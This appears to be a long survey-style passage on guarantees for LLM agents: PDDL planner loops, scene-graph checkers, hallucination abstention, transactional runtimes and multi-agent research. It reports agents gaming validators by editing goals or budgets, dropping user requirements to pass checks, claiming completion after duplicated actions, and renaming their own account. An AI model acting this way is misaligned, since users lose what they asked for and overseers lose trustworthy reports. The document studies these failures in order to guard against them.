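In LLM+P, a system that Liu and colleagues described in 2023, the LLM translates the request into a PDDL task file, a classical planner searches for a plan, and a last step translates the plan back into ordinary language. People write the domain file, which defines the actions, in advance. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* considers this a weakness in a factory, where the available actions can change.

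For the conference trip, the LLM would write a starting balance of €900 and a goal of having a ticket, a room and a taxi. If the planner is sound, its plan is valid for the two files, so the taxi comes last. If it is also complete and has time to finish, it is also correct for those files when it answers that no plan exists. Both guarantees assume that the files describe the traveller's situation and wishes. If the LLM leaves the taxi out of the goal, the planner will return a plan that is valid for the files but doesn't meet the traveller's needs.

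Later systems let the LLM write the domain file as well. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (first posted in 2025, since updated with newer models), an LLM orchestrator turns the request into structured notes and then into both PDDL files. A planner tries to solve the task, and a validator reports errors. The orchestrator then chooses an agent to repair the files. For example, one agent fixes syntax, and another compares the files with the request to find missing constraints. The system allows up to four rounds.

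| Tasks | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with the system | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocksworld, renamed | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, renamed | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
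| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

An LLM judge assigned these scores, so they are approximate, but the pattern is clear. The system helped GPT-5.4 greatly on the first four sets, where the model could describe the tasks much better than it could solve them. The system made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved nearly every task.

Translation can also make results worse. On hard versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the system raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from about 13% to 34% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. The planner returns only plans that are valid for the files it receives, so the drop probably came from files that were wrong or unsolvable.

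The trip-planning scores are low because the reference answers count a day of travel as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini counted it only in the city of departure. A planner can find a valid plan under either reading, and no validator can determine which one the traveller meant.

Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, write down exactly when such a loop stops. At round t it has a domain file 𝒟ₜ, a task file 𝒫ₜ and a plan ρₜ, and it ends when

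V(𝒟ₜ, 𝒫ₜ, ρₜ) = valid

where V is the validator. The user's request does not appear in this condition. The two files can also change from one round to the next, because some of the repair agents edit the starting state or the goal. Suppose that the traveller has only €700, so that no plan exists. An agent looking for mistakes could "correct" the balance to €900 or remove the hotel from the goal. The planner would then find a plan, and VAL would rightly pass it as valid for the edited files.

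Mangannavar and colleagues also reduced the cost of the loop by training a small model to choose the repair agent. They trained it on earlier runs that had ended in a plan the validator accepted. The cost of these choices fell from $0.18 to $0.004 per task, and the success rate was at least as high as with GPT-5 mini in the same role. The planner and validator did not change, so the guarantee is the same.

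### Decompositions inside an HTN planner

ChatHTN, the system by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, queries ChatGPT only when no hand-written method for a compound task leads to a plan. It sends ChatGPT the task, its preconditions and effects, the current state, and the available actions. It then uses a second prompt to match ChatGPT's answer to the exact names of those actions.

The planner replaces the compound task with the steps ChatGPT returns, followed by the verifier task. For "arrange the trip", ChatGPT might return only the flight and the hotel. Both actions are possible, but the verifier finds that the traveller has no taxi, so the planner abandons that decomposition.

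The researchers tested ChatHTN on one problem in each of three domains: delivering packages, running a household robot, and rescuing survivors. They removed methods for one task at a time and allowed five attempts with GPT-4 Turbo. ChatHTN found a plan in every solvable case they list, though one took all five attempts. When they made the problems unsolvable, the model still proposed steps, and ChatHTN rejected them.

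ChatHTN guarantees that its plan achieves the stated effects of every task it was given, provided that people have described the actions and effects correctly. Compound tasks have no stated effects in ordinary HTN planning, but ChatHTN needs preconditions and effects for each one, according to a follow-up paper, *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025). People can therefore leave out some methods but have to write these descriptions instead. If they forget to list the taxi among the effects of "arrange the trip", ChatHTN will accept a plan without one.

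### Checks against a model of the scene

A checker can make some repairs to a plan itself. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated household robots. It keeps a scene graph of the rooms, the objects and their relations, such as which cup is inside which cupboard. Its transition model covers nine actions, including going to an object, grasping it and opening a container.

An LLM writes the plan, and GAVEL applies this model to each action in turn. When an action fails, the missing precondition often determines the repair. If the robot is too far from a cup to grasp it, GAVEL inserts a step to move to the cup. If the cup is in a closed cupboard, GAVEL inserts steps to go to the cupboard and open it. It also adds steps to close containers and switch off dangerous appliances. GAVEL returns the plan to the LLM only if the model doesn't imply a repair.

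In the conference trip, a similar program could fix a taxi booked too early by inserting the hotel booking before it, since only that action provides a room. It could not determine how to fix the €60 shortfall, because either the flight or the hotel could be cheaper.

Wang and colleagues measured the two kinds of repair separately on 100 long household tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small model:

| Method | Tasks completed | LLM calls per task |
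|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 41.2% | 1.0 |
| Failures returned to the LLM | 76.4% | 2.7 |
| Automatic repairs only | 76.2% | 1.0 |
| Both | 91.8% | 1.5 |

GAVEL also helped stronger models. On 100 instructions that each contained several tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 24.6% alone and 99.2% with GAVEL, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 38.6% to 99.4%. Planning took almost no extra time with either model.

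A plan that passes GAVEL's check is executable in the scene graph, reaches the recorded goal, and leaves no opened container open. The graph covers logical relations but not geometry, so a plan to pick up a cup from an open cupboard next to the robot can pass even if the robot's arm can't reach the cup. The published algorithm also continues to execution after the LLM has used up its attempts, even if the last plan failed the check. A stricter version would stop there and return no plan.

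### Statistical limits on hallucinated actions

Sometimes nobody can write a transition model. After a cyberattack, for instance, the people repairing a network may not know what each action will change. Hammar and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for such cases, which doesn't need a transition model. They use the broad definition of a hallucinated action described earlier, which covers any action that doesn't bring the end of the task closer.

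Their system asks an LLM for several candidate actions. It then asks the LLM to predict how much time would remain after each one, and measures how far the predictions agree:

λ = exp(−(β/N) · Σ (Tᵢ − T̄)²)

N is the number of candidates, Tᵢ is the predicted time after candidate i, T̄ is the average prediction, and β sets how sharply disagreement lowers λ. The experiments used N = 3 and β = 0.9. With these values, three predictions of 5 give λ = 1, while predictions of 4, 5 and 6 give λ = 0.55. If λ is above a threshold, the system picks the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains and gets feedback, for example by testing an action on a virtual copy of the network.

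The guarantee comes from the choice of threshold. Hammar and colleagues collected 100 cases in which the system would have picked a hallucinated action, as judged by hand, and sorted them by λ. They set the threshold at the 96th smallest value, about 0.9. If a new hallucinated case comes from the same distribution, its λ is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 positions among the old values. Only five of these are above the threshold, so the chance that the system accepts the hallucinated action is at most 5%.

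That figure is the chance of accepting an action given that it is hallucinated. The share of accepted actions that are hallucinated can be higher. Let h be the share of cases in which the proposed action is hallucinated, κ the chance of accepting such an action, and a the chance of accepting a good one. The share is then

hκ / (hκ + (1 − h)a)

With κ = 5%, h = 20% and a = 60%, about 2% of the accepted actions are hallucinated. If κ stays at 5% but h rises to 60% and a falls to 30%, 20% of them are hallucinated. In the experiments, abstaining lowered the average rate of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%.

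The limit also applies to each action separately, so the chance that at least one hallucinated action gets through grows with the length of the plan. It holds only if new cases resemble the 100 old ones, which may not be true in security work, since attackers change their methods.

### The formal model and the user's intent

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, describe a plan that passed its checks but wasn't what the user had asked for. The user wanted two trucks to drive to their destinations in parallel, staying at least a metre apart, and a robot arm to unload them afterwards. An LLM wrote a plan and a set of constraints in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "unloading truck 1 begins only after truck 1 has arrived". A control tool then searched for movements that satisfied both the plan and the constraints.

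On direct routes, the trucks would have collided where their paths crossed. When the tool reported this, the LLM sometimes made the trucks take turns. The new plan was safe and executable, so the tool accepted it. The request for parallel movement had disappeared from the formal description, which was the tool's only record of it. In the worked example, the LLM found a better repair, with new routes on which both trucks could drive at the same time and stay about 7 metres apart.

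Another program in the system compares the plan with the constraints and reports contradictions. Every contradiction it reports is real, but it accepts a plan when the order of events alone doesn't show whether the plan contradicts a constraint. The same LLM writes both the plan and the constraints, so if it omits "in parallel" from both, the program has no contradiction to detect.

Dai and colleagues ran the system 140 times with GPT-5, on 28 requests in seven settings. The tool accepted a result in 128 runs (91.4%). Scripts and manual inspection showed that 123 of these (87.9% of all runs) did what the request asked. The other five, about 4% of the accepted results, did not. None of the five came from the truck setting, so these figures don't show how often the LLM made the trucks take turns.

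The feedback that led to the truck error also contributes much to the system's success. When the researchers told GPT-5 only that an error had occurred, its success rate fell from 87.9% to 63.6%. A detailed report gives the LLM a specific constraint to satisfy, but the LLM may do so by giving up something the report doesn't mention.

Something similar happened in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, where a solver plans production steps in a small factory. One request asked for transport to station 15, but the conveyor only runs from station 3 to station 7, so the sensible correction was station 7. In two of five repeats, the LLM instead proposed station 3, where the conveyor starts, and the solver found a valid plan that left out the transport. A person must approve each change to the planning model, but this can prevent such an error only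 if the person notices what the change will do.

Misread instructions can also become the main source of failure once a checker has removed most planning errors. Wang and colleagues examined 38 failures that remained in their larger, 500-instruction test of GAVEL. In 21, the system had picked out the wrong objects from the instruction. Only five involved a plan that could not be carried out, and nine involved a goal the robot didn't reach.

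A formal model can differ from the world as well as from the request. For example, a travel model might omit a visitor tax. Dai and colleagues tested an earlier system that plans robot movements on its own simplified grid. Depending on the model and the setting, it found a plan on the grid in 30% to 95% of runs, but none of those plans worked in a household simulator. The failures they saw arose when their own code translated the grid movements into the simulator's actions, so that code may partly explain the result.

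### What the formal model costs

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe writing down planning knowledge as a long-standing bottleneck. For the conference trip, people could do part of this work once, by writing and testing the three booking actions, and reuse the result for every traveller. But the balance and the goal change with each request, so an LLM would have to translate them again and could make a new mistake each time. It therefore makes sense to show the user the goal in plain words before planning starts, as the factory system does. Its solver begins only after the user has confirmed the goal.

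The planner also restricts what the model can contain. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* often uses Fast Downward, and instructs its orchestrator to reject or repair files that use features such as numeric quantities. The requirement that at least €40 remains for the taxi would use such a quantity, so somebody would have to replace the balance with simple facts, such as "the traveller can afford the hotel", or choose a different planner. Bohnet and colleagues note that classical planners are less suited than LLMs to planning holiday trips and meetings, which people usually describe in ordinary language.

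A planner without an LLM also lacks everyday knowledge. Wang and colleagues compared GAVEL with a method that plans only from the differences between the current scene graph and the goal. That method completed 60.2% of their 500 instructions and failed every one that required running an appliance, because a goal such as "the plate is washed" doesn't include the fact that a dishwasher washes plates. GAVEL, which uses Qwen3-8B to supply such procedures and the scene graph to check them, completed 92.6%.

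Repeated checking can take time. In tests by Dai and colleagues, successful runs with GPT-5 took 314 seconds on average, compared with 184 seconds for a version that stopped the first time the control tool failed. That version succeeded in only 54.3% of runs.

A developer doesn't have to formalise everything. A travel-booking agent could use a checker for the budget, the dates and the order of the bookings, and let the LLM choose a quiet hotel near the venue. The guarantee would then cover only those three things, so the traveller would still have to judge the hotel.

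## What protects the outside world when a plan stops halfway?

An agent arranging the €900 conference trip may book the hotel first and then find that the flight has sold out. The traveller now has a €360 room but no flight. Nothing in a plain agent loop makes the agent cancel the room. The agent gets an error message and writes another step, which might be a cancellation, a search for another flight, or a final report.

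Databases handle this problem with transactions, groups of changes that the database treats as one unit. Transactions guarantee atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability (ACID). Systems that send requests over a network also need safe retries, which depend on idempotence, and a way to recover after a crash.

| Guarantee | Meaning | On the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All the changes take effect, or none do | The traveller ends up with both the room and the ticket, or with neither |
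| Consistency | Stated rules hold before and after | Total spending never exceeds €900 |
| Isolation | Tasks that run at the same time don't interfere | A second agent doesn't treat the €360 as spent while the first may still cancel the room |
| Durability | A finished change survives a crash | After a restart, the system still has the hotel's booking number |
| Idempotence | Repeating a request has no further effect | If the hotel's reply gets lost and the agent asks again, the traveller still has one room |
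| Recovery | After a crash, the system works out what happened, then finishes or reverses it | The system finds a room without a ticket and cancels the room |

A database can offer these guarantees because it controls all its data. It keeps changes provisional until it commits them, then makes them all permanent together. The hotel and the airline are separate companies with no shared commit. Workflow engines, which run long sequences of steps for businesses, save their progress and retry failed steps, but *Atomix* notes that engines such as Temporal don't hold back a step's outside effects until the related work is ready. Agent research has mostly neglected the problem. Of the 435 works covered in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, only 27 offer any way to roll back.

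### Retrying without booking twice

The standard remedy for a lost reply is an idempotency key, a label attached to the request. The service carries out the request at most once per key and returns the original result for any repeat.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work. In 25,930 runs, a program compared what the agent should have done with a ledger of what the services had actually done. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. The six stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, still duplicated some actions:

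| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the service returned an error | 8% |
| It was still in transit and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

These models usually checked what had happened before trying again. Checking works if the first request has already taken effect or never will. If the request is still in transit, the check finds nothing, the agent sends another, and both take effect.

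Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this. Suppose a flight booking request times out at time t₀ and the airline doesn't accept idempotency keys. The request has either vanished or will take effect after a delay δ, and the agent can't tell which until the booking shows up in the airline's list. If the request has vanished, an agent that always finishes booking the trip within time T must send another one by t₀ + T. The agent will also send a second request if the first is merely late and δ is longer than T + λ, where λ is the time a booking takes to appear in the list. The traveller will then get two tickets.

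An agent can avoid this by waiting if it knows the longest possible delay. When every late request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait produced the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait worked in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When every service used keys and a program attached them, 94% of runs succeeded in an average of 1.5 minutes.

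Most agents used idempotency keys without such a program. When every service accepted them, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Being able to check could be a disadvantage, since the stronger models duplicated about 30% of the non-idempotent actions they could check, compared with 13% of the actions they couldn't check. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

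### Why agents make the old problems harder

An ordinary program can retry by sending the same request again, but an LLM writes the request afresh. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes the key from the request itself:

k = hash(agent, action type, payload, time period)

The hash turns these details into a short code, and the payload is the content of the request. If the agent first asks for "Hotel Astoria, 3 nights" and then for "Astoria Hotel, three nights", the two codes differ and the hotel may accept both bookings. Wang and colleagues list this as one way agents differ from conventional software. Li saw agents change the key themselves, for example by adding "-retry1" to it. This happened only twice in the tests with late requests, but it caused a duplicate both times. Li suggests that the harness fix one key for each intended action and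 override any new key from the model.

A database can confirm that a record hasn't changed since it was saved, but not that the record was true. If the agent cancels the wrong booking and notes "hotel cancelled", durable storage will preserve that false note through every restart.

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state. If the flight fails and the framework restores a checkpoint from before the hotel booking, the agent's state no longer includes the booking, but the hotel still has it. The agent may then book another room. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) adds that an LLM can act differently each time it restarts from the same checkpoint, so the second room might be in a different hotel, which would have no record of the first key. Restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, but almost none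 of those runs had changed an outside system.

### Cancelling in reverse order

*SagaLLM* borrows the saga, a method that Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987 for long database transactions. A saga splits the work into steps T₁, …, Tₙ and pairs each with a compensating action C₁, …, Cₙ. Each step takes effect immediately. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

so it cancels the most recent step first. The paper's example is a $5,000 trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne:

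| Step | Booking | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Flight to Berlin | Cancel and pay any fee |
| T₂ | Berlin hotel | Cancel under the hotel's policy |
| T₃ | Train to Cologne | Cancel under the railway's policy |
| T₄ | Cologne hotel | Cancel under the hotel's policy |
| T₅ | Return flight from Cologne | Cancel and pay any fee |

If the return flight is unavailable, the system cancels the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight. The LLM then revises the affected part of the itinerary, and the user approves the new version before booking resumes. On the conference trip, the hotel was the only booking made before the flight failed, so the system would cancel only the room.

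Cancelling a booking doesn't always restore the original state. If the hotel keeps €50, the traveller has €850 left, which still covers the €820 trip. After a second failed attempt with the same fee, the traveller has €800 and can no longer afford it. Cancelling a non-refundable ticket doesn't return the money, and a confirmation email can't be unsent. The agent can send a correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message. Sagas also give up some isolation, since other people and programs can see each booking before the whole trip is certain.

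The compensating action can itself be wrong. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for asking an LLM to find the compensating action for each tool, because the LLM may hallucinate one. A developer can avoid this by specifying each tool's compensating action in advance, at least for a fixed set of tools.

The experiments in *SagaLLM* (March 2025) tested rescheduling, not failed bookings. In one, friends had to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and at 1 p.m. an accident tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver, Pat, set off for the airport after 1 p.m., although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions so that a new plan starts from what has already happened. The paper gives no figures for the extra time or cost.

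### Holding effects back

A system can avoid having to cancel some actions by delaying them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that treats a whole agent task as one transaction. File changes go into a separate copy of the workspace, where the agent can read them as if they were real. Emails, messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. The runtime also tracks which results the agent used to produce later ones.

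When the task is ready, Cordon checks all of this together. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the outside actions. If it fails, Cordon discards both. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log, and prepares a message for colleagues. Each step looks normal, but the message may reveal the key. Checking each tool call separately can miss this, but Cordon can trace the message back to the log.

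The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each with a harmful action that becomes apparent only across several steps. A plain agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The test favoured Cordon because the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk it checks for. On ordinary tasks from two public benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

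Cordon's effect on task time depended on approvals. When every approval was granted, the average task took 31.4 seconds, 22.7% longer than the plain agent's 25.6 seconds. Without the wait for approvals, tasks were 24.6% to 27.9% faster than with the plain agent. They also needed fewer model calls, partly because Cordon stopped some harmful tasks early, so ordinary tasks may not benefit as much.

For the conference trip, an outbox would hold every booking request until the whole plan had passed the check. But the agent couldn't see the airline's answer until the requests were sent, so the hotel could accept its request just as the airline sold its last seat, again leaving a room without a flight. Chen and colleagues therefore promise automatic rollback only for local files. Once an outside action has left the outbox, Cordon can only record it for review or compensation.

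*Atomix* makes reservations at once, so the agent gets real confirmations, and holds back only what nobody can reverse, such as the confirmation email. The researchers compared this with other methods in 500 cases where a workflow failed and the email should not have gone out:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 100% |
| Restarting from a checkpoint | 40% |
| Compensating actions only | 80% |
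| Atomix | 0% |
| Atomix with the email marked as reversible | 60% |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The last row shows how much the results depend on the developer's description of each tool. Even with correct descriptions, Atomix can't make two irreversible actions atomic, because it has to release them one after the other and the second can fail after the first has succeeded. Avoiding this would require the outside services to cooperate. For example, an airline and a hotel could each hold a provisional reservation until the agent confirmed both, but most services offer no common way to do this.

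### Database rules for an agent's own work

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts all four ACID properties to agents. An agent won't follow the same path every time, so its version places conditions on the result. A task's effects become visible only if all its required operations and checks succeed. Otherwise, the system reverses or compensates for whatever it can.

One data analysis agent follows this principle. It works in cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. If validation fails, the agent retries, and the system keeps the failed attempt out of both the saved files and the agent's memory, because earlier errors can lead the agent into new ones. Without this isolation, its score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0 to 78.3.

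On the 104 tasks of KramaBench, a data-analysis benchmark, the agent scored 74.6 and Claude Code scored 64.0, both using Qwen3.5. The agent took 22.8 code steps per task, compared with 9.4 for Claude Code, and cost $0.10 instead of $0.08. With GLM-5.2, a stronger model, the agent's lead was smaller, at 77.4 to 74.2, and it cost $0.61 instead of $0.12.

These results concern files that the system can discard, and the tests included no payments or bookings. The consistency check is also weaker than a database's, which can enforce an exact rule, such as a balance that never falls below zero. Sun and colleagues instead use error messages, an LLM's review, and a small model's estimates of how well the evidence supports each decision. A wrong result can pass this check, and the system then saves it as finished work.

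### Recording an unknown outcome

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) offers a more modest guarantee. Before contacting an outside service, the runtime saves a record of the intended action. It then sends the request and records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. If the computer crashes during a flight booking, the record shows after the restart that the airline may have sold a ticket.

The runtime doesn't send the request again. If the developer has provided a way to look up the airline's receipt, the runtime can use it to check whether the request went through. Otherwise, the outcome stays unknown, and the runtime can mark the task as needing attention. This prevents a blind retry from buying a second ticket, but it may leave the trip unfinished until a person steps in.

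Zhang states that the runtime guarantees neither exactly-once execution nor automatic compensation. A cancellation needs its own permission and record. The runtime passed all 33 scripted safety tasks and handled crashes at all six points tested. It also sent no duplicate requests in 12 further runs with a real model, some of which included a customer refund after a restart. Zhang makes no claim about how much the runtime slows an agent down.

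### Deleted files and a renamed account

In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated workplace workflows, an agent ran a cleanup command that would have deleted many files. The command stayed inside a folder the agent was allowed to change, so a rule about permitted folders would not have stopped it. Cordon recorded the deletions as pending, found that they exceeded a set limit, and discarded them. A plain agent's deletions took effect immediately. A backup could also restore deleted files, but it might undo good work done since the last copy.

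The other case is the agent that renamed its own account to "Alex Turner" and then waited for a reply. Wang and colleagues note that restoring the agent's own state would not have changed the name back. A saga could have restored the old name if the system had saved it first and recognised that the run had failed. But the agent kept reporting that it was waiting, so it might never have triggered the reversal. A rule against changing accounts would have been more useful, since the task didn't require any account changes. A compensating action could not have recalled the message the agent sent to the wrong colleague.

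### When a transaction carries out the wrong plan

A transaction reverses a plan only if the system detects a failure. If the agent has the wrong month for the conference, the flight, hotel and taxi may all still be available. Each booking then succeeds, the total stays below €900, and the system saves every confirmation, so nothing triggers a reversal. Idempotency keys prevent duplicate tickets, but they don't check the month.

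*Atomix* leaves this kind of check to the developer, who can add a test that runs just before the commit. The test could compare the booked dates with the conference website, or use a validator like those that check plans in advance. If the test found the wrong month, Atomix would cancel the reservations and discard the email. But if the test took its dates from the agent's own notes, it would miss the error and approve the trip.

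## Which tasks does decomposition by a language model handle well?

Suppose that the traveller wants only a briefing on the conference city, not a booked trip. The agent may still have the wrong month, so its notes on the weather and the festivals will be wrong. But nobody has paid for anything, and the traveller can correct the notes in a few minutes. Five properties make guarantees less necessary for a task like this:

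- Its steps have few strict preconditions. The agent can read about restaurants before it knows anything about trams.
- The steps can run in almost any order, or at the same time.
- People judge the result by degree. A briefing with one weak paragraph is still useful, while a trip without a hotel room is not.
- Revision is cheap, because a sentence costs less to change than a ticket.
- The effects stay in a draft until somebody acts on it.

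Errors matter less when a result is judged by degree than when every step must succeed. Suppose an agent looks up 50 facts and gets each one right 96% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. A plan that needed 50 bookings to succeed at the same rate would usually fail, while a report would contain 48 correct facts and two wrong ones on average.

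Those two errors are easy to fix and harmless only if a reader checks the report and finds them before relying on it.

### Research with several agents

Research has most of these properties. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 system in which an orchestrator divides a question among workers. The orchestrator saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts off its context after 200,000 tokens. It then typically starts three to five workers and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover.

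The workers search in parallel, each with its own context window, and send back condensed findings. The orchestrator combines these and starts more workers if something is missing. At the end, a separate agent matches the report's claims to passages in the sources and adds the citations.

Early versions divided the work badly. When workers received only an instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Some orchestrators started 50 workers for a simple question, and some agents kept searching for sources that didn't exist. These were the same redundant, omitted and hallucinated steps, but they wasted tokens and time rather than a traveller's money.

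On an internal research test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 workers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. This is presumably a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the question and found the answers, while the single agent failed after a slow, step-by-step search. The question suits division unusually well because each company's board can be looked up separately.

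Besides dividing the work well, the team had the advantage of using more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem.

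### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a Google-led study that gave teams and single agents the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. They tested nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single agent also breaks its task into steps, so the comparison shows the effect of dividing the work among several agents, not the effect of planning.

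They organised the teams in four ways. In independent teams, a program joined the workers' answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams discussed the task among themselves, and hybrid teams did both. The table gives the range across the four kinds, relative to a single agent:

| Benchmark | Task | Change in success with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | An entry-level analyst's questions | +57% to +81% |
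| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In the finance tasks, a single agent looked through news and company filings one after another and didn't get far enough in any of them. A centralised team searched them in parallel, and success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

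PlanCraft has strict preconditions, since the right materials must be in the right places before the agent can make anything. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into position and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third worker was necessary, because the look-up took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents used up budget that a single agent could use for reasoning. Success fell from 56.8% with a single agent to between 17.0% and 34.6% with teams, depending on the kind of team.

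These two benchmarks support the idea that dividing work helps when the order of steps is loose but not when it is strict. Finding information online also has few preconditions, yet in the web tests the best kind of team gained only 9%, and independent teams did much worse than one agent. The tests and models differ from Anthropic's, but the contrast suggests that much of Anthropic's 90.2% gain came from the larger budget.

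Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Newer models pass that level on many tasks, so a team of agents may now help less often than it did in 2025. The evidence is more limited for the two computing benchmarks, where each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks. The researchers' statistical model explains just 37% of the variation in success, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing.

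Dividing a task doesn't always require separate agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) gives one agent a library of skills to choose from. The single agent performed nearly as well as a team of agents, while using far fewer tokens and causing less delay. Once the library grew past a certain size, the agent became worse at picking the right skill, mainly because some skills were easy to confuse.

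### Errors from merging and citing

Combining the workers' results can introduce errors into the final report even when the workers do well. In the independent teams that Kim and colleagues tested, no agent compared the answers, so one worker's mistake went straight into the result. The researchers used the agents' logs to estimate how much errors spread and caused extra work. The estimate was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, where an orchestrator could catch mistakes before merging the answers.

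These numbers don't mean that teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. For that, the study uses a simpler ratio,

A = E_team / E_single

where E is the share of tasks that fail. This ratio was about 1.1 to 1.3, so if one agent failed half of its tasks, a team would fail 55% to 65% of them.

An orchestrator can also lose information that its workers had. Suppose a worker reads that the trams run until midnight except during the festival, but reports only that they run until midnight. The orchestrator has never seen the page, so it can't restore the exception. Kim and colleagues call this loss a "coordination tax", because each worker has to compress what it knows into a message. A single agent avoids it as long as everything fits into its context window.

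Citations have a similar weakness. Adding them at the end can expose a claim that has no source, but only if the citing agent reports that it found none. Anthropic uses an LLM judge to score reports for accuracy, citations, completeness and source quality. Human testers still found problems that automated tests had missed, such as invented answers to unusual questions. They also noticed that early agents tended to choose content farms (sites that publish low-quality text to attract search traffic) over academic papers. A claim can match its citation to such a site and still be false.

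Invented citations are easier to catch because a reader can look each one up, as with an invented software package. Checking prevents most of the harm only if it happens while the text is still a draft. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

### Summaries and long-form writing

*BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) compared two common ways to divide the task of summarising a long document, using books that were too long for the models of the time. In hierarchical merging, an LLM summarises each part, then merges the summaries until one remains. In incremental updating, it reads the parts in order and revises a running summary after each. Merging produced more coherent summaries, but updating kept more detail, which readers sometimes preferred.

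Both methods can lose details that a reader of the whole book would keep. Suppose a detective novel mentions a muddy boot in chapter 2 and explains it in chapter 30. Merging may drop the boot, because the call that summarises chapter 2 does not include the explanation. Updating may keep the boot, but it may also keep a wrong guess about the murderer.

Many current models can read a whole book at once, so the main reason for dividing it has gone. Dividing it can still help make sure that nothing is left out. The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues showed that agents often skip files even when everything fits into their context windows. If a program sends every chapter to the model in turn, each chapter is certain to reach the model. This small execution guarantee comes from the program's loop, not from the model's own decomposition, and it doesn't ensure that any of the summaries is right.

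The usual way to divide long-form writing is to write an outline, then one passage at a time. Yang, Tian and colleagues tested a version of this on stories of more than 2,000 words in *Re3* (2022). Their program first had an LLM write a plan. For each passage, it put the plan and the current state of the story into the prompt, generated several continuations, picked the best, and edited it to remove contradictions.

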